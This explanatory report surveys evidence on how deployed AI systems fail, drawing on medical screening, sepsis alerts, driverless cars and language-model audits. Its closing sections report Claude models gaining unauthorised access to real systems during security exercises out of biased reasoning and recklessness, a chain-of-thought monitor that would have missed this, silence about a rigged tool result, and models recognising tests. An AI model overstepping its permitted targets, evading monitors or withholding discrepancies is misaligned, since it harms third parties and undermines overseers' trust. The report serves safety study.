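An AI that experts trust can badly mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-rays used to find breast cancer) after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment didn't measure how often a real product would mislead its users, or whether patients would be worse off overall.

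A Swedish trial addressed those questions directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two screening procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software determined whether an examination needed one radiologist or two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026).

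| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has found nothing. The trial mainly tested whether AI would raise their number by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI procedure therefore passed, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported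 mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit of AI, because it includes every extra cancer found, whether or not finding it helped the patient. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise, and some might never have caused harm.

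The trial is still much stronger evidence of safety in use than any explanation of Transpara's decisions could be. It tested the software, the radiologists and the procedure together, and nobody had to know which image features the model used. If radiologists had trusted the software too much and so missed cancers, many of these should have appeared later as interval cancers. Women's later diagnoses also supplied the ground truth that developers usually lack after release.

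For the same reason, the result is hard to extend beyond the one version of one product that was tested in Swedish screening. A new version, another make of scanner or a country with different patients could change the outcome. Repeating the trial would be slow, since the full results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. A reliable account of which image features the software uses could help a hospital judge whether the Swedish result applies to its own patients. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting examinations from that of helping radiologists read them.

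### What developers report about their own practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2019) found that explanations mostly served machine learning engineers debugging their own models, rather than the people affected by the models' decisions. The finding came from interviews with about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations, a third of them from non-profit bodies such as universities and think tanks. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led a separate set of about 20 interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who hoped to use explanations but did not yet do so.

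Engineers are much better placed to use explanations than the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, because they can compare hundreds of heat maps, alter the inputs and retrain the model. The failure of explanations to help those clinicians therefore doesn't show that they fail as debugging tools. The experiments with planted faults test that use more directly.

Survey evidence about attacks is bleak but old. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. The sample excluded startups and included only organisations with fairly mature machine learning work. Such organisations were probably better prepared than most, so the wider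 picture in 2020 may have been worse. But the sample was small and not random, so it can't provide a reliable percentage for industry as a whole.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Boenisch and colleagues reached a similar view from a study of 72 participants. Awareness of security and privacy threats was low because practitioners prioritised making their systems work. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found more defences in organisations that had faced threats or expected to become targets.

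All three studies predate the wide use of language model agents, so they can't show how many companies now prepare for prompt injection. *Comparative Insights* includes newer interviews with industry professionals, but it models them on the work of Kumar and colleagues and focuses on how people's backgrounds affect their concern about attacks. Estimating current preparedness would require a larger sample and questions about agents and the data they can access.

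Even a large survey would record only what people know and are willing to disclose. A company that doesn't monitor for attacks can truthfully report that it has seen none, and may look safer than a company that monitors and finds some. Companies may also report having defences that don't work, as adaptive attacks showed with published defences. Engineers who report that heat maps helped them may be right, but their impressions aren't enough to show it, because the maps from guided backpropagation also looked convincing at first. To learn whether explanations help with debugging, a company could record the faults its engineers find with and without them, then check each fault by changing the model and testing it again.

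## What the records of deployed systems show

Records from deployed systems avoid the main weakness of laboratory tests because they cover real patients, roads and requests in their real proportions. They can therefore show how often a system fails in use. But usually no comparable group went without the system, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The correct answer may never become known, or may depend on what the system told people. The records also include only the failures that someone, often the company selling the product, noticed and reported.

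### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and survival depends on early treatment. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

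In a study published in 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

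Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital found that the model performed much worse when only its early scores were counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for scores from the whole stay, 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis from the tests and treatments they ordered.

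Unlike the scanner mark, this shortcut works at every hospital, because doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis. The model could therefore have scored well on a benchmark that held out a hospital, and its alerts would still have come too late to help. The timestamps in the hospital's records showed the problem.

The first version was also a kind of logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs that is among the easiest models to interpret. One input was antibiotics. Someone who read the list of inputs and thought about when doctors prescribe antibiotics might have suspected the problem, but would have needed the field data to learn how much of the model's accuracy depended on it.

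Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each health system tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Its AUROC dropped slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

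The table gives the new version's results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases the model could score.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Alerts that were right | Sepsis patients left out for lack of a usable score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
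| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column counts patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a standard blood test was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in that situation, so the AUROC figures leave these patients out.

A hospital can't safely use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases the model could score. Because all four systems had tuned the model, the study doesn't show how well it works untuned. By August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original.

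### When an alert changes the answer key

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. A case that everyone missed was therefore counted as a patient without sepsis. Alerts can also raise their own measured accuracy by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 alerts concern patients whom the records would have labelled as septic anyway. If the alerts prompt these orders for 50 more patients, whose organs are failing for some other reason, the share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20% to 25%, although the model is no better.

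Wong and colleagues think the effect was small in their study, because the rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched versions and the old version already sent alerts in the same way. This is good evidence against a large distortion from the switch, but not against one that both versions cause.

A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The model scored patients in 198,494 visits. Its AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one that public health officials use. The patients and scores were the same each time, but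 the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

The AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they use to assess suspected sepsis. Some of the new version's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

None of these studies measured whether the alerts save lives. Measuring that would take a trial like the Swedish one on mammograms, and such trials are rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025.

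### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls give a rough idea of what goes wrong with devices after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research had reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require a prospective test on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

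Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their manufacturers. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Other differences between the devices may explain much of that gap. After adjusting for these, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.

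Many recalls may also have little to do with machine learning. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of software-only products.

A more basic weakness of recall counts is that they don't show how often a device was used. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that more hospitals use these companies' products, so more people can notice a fault. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because hardly anyone uses or checks it.

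*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of incident reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, vague or inaccurate. The reports also left out the risks that the paper describes as most significant, such as training data that don't represent the patients.

### Two kinds of decline

The best evidence on drift, a gradual loss of performance after release, comes from a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The score ranks veterans by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died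 fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false alarms. Performance had held steady until the pandemic.

The fall seems to reflect a drop in hospital admissions and deaths rather than worse ranking by the formula. The share of all veterans who went into hospital or died dropped from 3.76% in the first year to 2.97% in the last. In the first year, the top tenth contained 48% of them. If it had still contained 48% in the last year, correct alarms would have been 1.43% of all veterans, or 14.3% of the top tenth. So nearly the whole decline would have happened even if the formula had kept catching the same share of cases, because it went on flagging a tenth of veterans when fewer of them were about to go into hospital or die.

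Staff who follow up the alarms have the same extra work either way. But the remedy differs, because flagging fewer people would help and retraining the model might not. Kolla and colleagues removed the inputs that had changed most, but this didn't reduce the drift.

Other declines have nothing to do with the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. The count revealed this fault, which a test before release could not have found, within about a week.

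Such a count can't show whether the outputs are right. For three algorithms, Mayo also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected by hand in their ordinary work, which provide some ground truth. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

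### Waymo's crash record

The failures of driverless cars are better documented than those of most medical software, because a crash is easier to recognise than a missed diagnosis and US rules require companies to report it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has analysed more than 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

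The comparison starts with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

$$E = \sum_c m_c h_c$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of miles Waymo drove in area $c$, and $h_c$ is the human rate of injury crashes per mile there. If Waymo's cars had $W$ crashes, the reduction is $1 - W/E$. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. It puts the difference $E - W$ at 841 crashes, so $E$ must be about 1,025 and $W$ about 185. A difference that large can't be due to chance.

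The figure for serious injuries depends on far fewer events. An earlier Waymo release, covering 220 million miles through March 2026, reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. With so few actual crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes data files that link its crashes to the federal reports, so others can check the count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This result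 supports Waymo's general conclusion, although the two percentages cover different years and kinds of crash.

In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. This is easy to miss in the total because Austin accounted for only 7% of Waymo's miles in the five areas through March 2026, compared with 90% for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that the cars in the comparison sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. The Verge Today reports Waymo's reply that this is unlikely to explain such a large reduction, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. The group also notes that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This objection is weaker because the comparison's precision depends on the number of crashes,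 not on Waymo's share of national traffic. It matters more for deaths, which are too rare for a precise comparison over the distance Waymo has driven.

A stronger objection is that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo says the human crash rates are also for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

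### The closed freeway

In November 2026, Fortune reported that several of Waymo's driverless cars had entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

The incident would therefore not have been counted as a crash, even if the count had covered freeways. Crash records omit mistakes that happen not to cause a crash, and for rare situations those mistakes may be the only warning of a problem.

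A low average crash rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an unusual road layout accounts for one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 of Waymo's 271 million. At the average human rate, drivers would have 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars crashed at 20 times that rate there, they would have two. The total would rise from 185 to 187, and the reported reduction would still be 82%.

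Cars that share software can also make the same mistake on the same day. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may not, but a whole fleet may misread it until engineers change the software or take the cars off the road. This is a reason to test cars in staged or simulated rare situations instead of waiting for enough of those situations to appear in the crash record, though the crash record remains the better evidence on ordinary city driving.

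### Language models in tests and in real use

Testing a language model can change the behaviour that developers want to measure, because the model may recognise the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for it in Claude using natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They suggested the same in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion in those runs. The figure was under 1% in real conversations.

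The exact percentages may be unreliable because the descriptions sometimes contain false statements. The real conversations came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. Everyday chats also differ from coding problems in many ways besides being real, so a comparison with real coding sessions would be fairer. Even when a model recognised a test, it may not have behaved differently because of it.

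At OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This contrasts with the common worry that models behave better when they know that someone is watching.

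The models' reasoning suggests why. They wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, and many guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that expects planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across.

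Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result means developers can't correct a test score just by assuming that real behaviour is worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for ranking the models than for predicting how often each would ignore a warning.

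Another OpenAI team made its test material more realistic by taking real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model and having a new model rewrite the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a trial on four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is barely better than chance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see the real data, which makes the result more convincing.

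The method has limits for rare failures and for agents. A failure that never appears in 1.3 million conversations could still have a true rate of about two in a million, which would mean many cases in a service with hundreds of millions of users. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so the tester has to simulate the replies of the agent's tools. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, even when the conversation is real.

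Some failures appear only when a system is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed.

### What monitoring still lacks

Most organisations that use AI lack records comparable to Waymo's crash reports or OpenAI's millions of conversations. The US government study by Rao and colleagues quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring systems after release. According to Mondaq, the study found no standard way to detect drift in systems that can give different answers to the same input. It also found no agreed definition of an AI incident and no central place to report one. A hospital and a bank could therefore have the same fault in the same model without either learning about the other's.

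Responsibility is often divided as well. One company may train a model, a second may build a product on it and a third may put the product into service, and each sees only part of what happens. For example, the company that trained a model used in a hospital may never learn that a patient was harmed, and the hospital may not know that the model has changed. User feedback is often too sparse or biased to help, and according to the study, usage data don't reliably show what a user was trying to do.

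The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release, and to use the findings to manage risks. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq argues that providers also need technical standards and clearer guidance on how to comply.

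## Investigations of individual failures

Records can show how often a deployed system fails, but a lasting repair usually depends on knowing why. Investigators can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected cause and leaving everything else alone. If the diagnosis is right, the failure should disappear. Only some of the best-known investigations included this test, some with interpretability tools and some without.

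### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. The model had an AUROC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from a hospital network in Indiana.

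Another sign of failure was that the same model did much better on the mixture of scans than on either hospital's scans alone, where its AUROC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The difference in how common pneumonia was at the two hospitals explains this. About 34% of Mount Sinai's scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, using only the hospital, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixture.

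Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of scans from both. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. The maps also showed that removing the token would not have helped much, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

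These heat maps came from the network that recognised hospitals, so they couldn't show that the pneumonia model used the same information. Zech and colleagues tested whether it did by changing the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

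| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed on test data from the hospitals it was trained on. This is much stronger evidence than the heat maps, and it suggests balancing the disease rate across sources as a repair. The drop in performance in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. A developer who looked only at accuracy at the training hospitals would have rejected the balanced model, which scored lowest there.

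Training at a single hospital is not safe either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department scans from its ward scans every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues found these differences by looking through the images.

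### COVID-19 models that read the markings

In 2020, several research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive scans from one source and their negative scans from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such models using 408 scans from a COVID-19 collection gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH.

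DeGrave and colleagues report that their models had an average AUROC of 0.992 on new scans from the same sources as the training data, but 0.76 on scans from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish scans scored 0.995 on new Spanish scans and 0.70 on scans from the original sources. Ordinary testing on outside data was therefore enough to expose the failure. The researchers ruled out model complexity as the explanation because simpler models had the same gap. They also ruled out positive scans without visible signs of the disease, because the gap remained when they tested only on positive scans in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

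Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the diaphragm and the edges of the image. A second tool used networks that learned to make negative scans look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected cues by editing the scans. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan, the model's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose from about one in a million to one in two. Only four of 1,000 random patch swaps of the same size raised it more. The positive scan's estimate fell more than it did with any random patch, but it was still about 99%. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative scan raised its estimate from roughly 0.001% to 0.8%, which would not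 change the diagnosis. The models clearly used these cues, but examples like these can't show how often a cue determined the diagnosis.

The investigation also gave a reason to distrust good results on data from outside hospitals. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative scans in a similar way in both datasets, so a model that relied on positioning could keep some of its accuracy on the Spanish data without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from shortcuts that worked in both datasets.

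The main fix was again better data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the data had a sizeable effect, while new network designs had a limited one. The team recommends collecting both positive and negative scans from every participating hospital. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes such a test could still contain a shortcut that no network was trained to detect.

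DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one was in several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. The audit therefore came early enough to serve as a warning, which is easier than explaining harm that has already happened.

### The Tempe crash and the car's log

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own records, according to *Blind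 Spot* and WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| The next few seconds | Switched between "car", "bicycle" and "other", and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
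| 1.2 | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely |

Uber's system failed in large part because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Software predicts where an object is going by comparing its positions over time. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about four metres in three seconds, which is easy to detect if the software treats every sighting as the same object. Each time the label changed, Uber's system lost the evidence that she was moving.

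Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. There were also failures outside the software's perception. The car's emergency braking was disabled, according to KQED, and police found that the human operator had been watching a television show.

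Investigators could reach this diagnosis without interpretability tools because the car's software had separate parts for detecting, labelling, tracking and planning, and the log recorded what each part passed on. A heat map might have helped explain why the label kept changing, but it could not have shown that each change erased the object's history, because that was a rule in the surrounding software. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering, the log would have held much less of this information.

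The log is weaker evidence about which fault mattered most, because steadier labels, continuous tracking, working emergency brakes or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg's life. Engineers can test the software faults by replaying the recorded sensor data through a version of the software with one rule changed. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber made extensive changes to the system afterwards. Detailed logs would be just as useful for explaining a failure like Waymo's at the closed freeway.

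### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the messages contained no obvious reason for it. One message that the model answered in Russian mentioned vodka, a possible trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers then applied a natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote in it. They rarely named other foreign languages, so the tool was not naming languages at random.

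This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. Someone might have translated a user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

The guess came before the search, so the explanation is unlikely to have been made up to fit the data. But finding the examples does not prove that they caused the behaviour. A direct test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the wrong-language answers stop. It is also unclear how much time the tool saved. An engineer could have written a short program to find training examples whose questions and answers were in different languages, and might have thought to do so from the symptom alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude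 Opus could guess the causes in four published cases from the behaviour alone, which is a reason for caution about crediting the tool here.

In another case from the same audit, Claude was asked to use a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal components affect an output, supported the account of the early calculation and showed that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. Reading the conversation would not have revealed this,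 but the evidence doesn't settle whether Claude's silence was dishonest.

### What Claude represented during the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that the exercises were simulated and had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation.

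That diagnosis rested largely on the models' chain of thought, and Anthropic later revised it. In a longer assessment, the company says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. In its chain of thought, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

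The researchers next edited the record of the incident, restarted the model from that point and counted how often it took the same kind of action.

| Edit to the record | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Clues that the target was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45% |
| A plain statement that the target was on the live internet | No run continued by the original route |
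| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | 90% of runs stopped |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stopped |

The clues in the first row changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did, which suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation. Belief still mattered to some extent, since the plain statement stopped the original plan. But in 22% of the runs with that statement, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

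Investigators used interpretability tools to examine the narrower question of whether the model's activations represented the environment as real while its text described it as simulated. Natural language autoencoders gave some sign of this in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. The 44 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoders give the same reading in exercises that are simulated, because a model thinking about whether something is simulated may well represent the idea of "real" without believing that the environment is real.

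In another incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When researchers restarted it from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Reading the original record alone could therefore lead someone to overestimate how reliably the model stops once it learns that its target is real.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments that target alignment reduced it on a separate test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so they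 might behave differently on real systems.

The investigation also found that a new chain-of-thought monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

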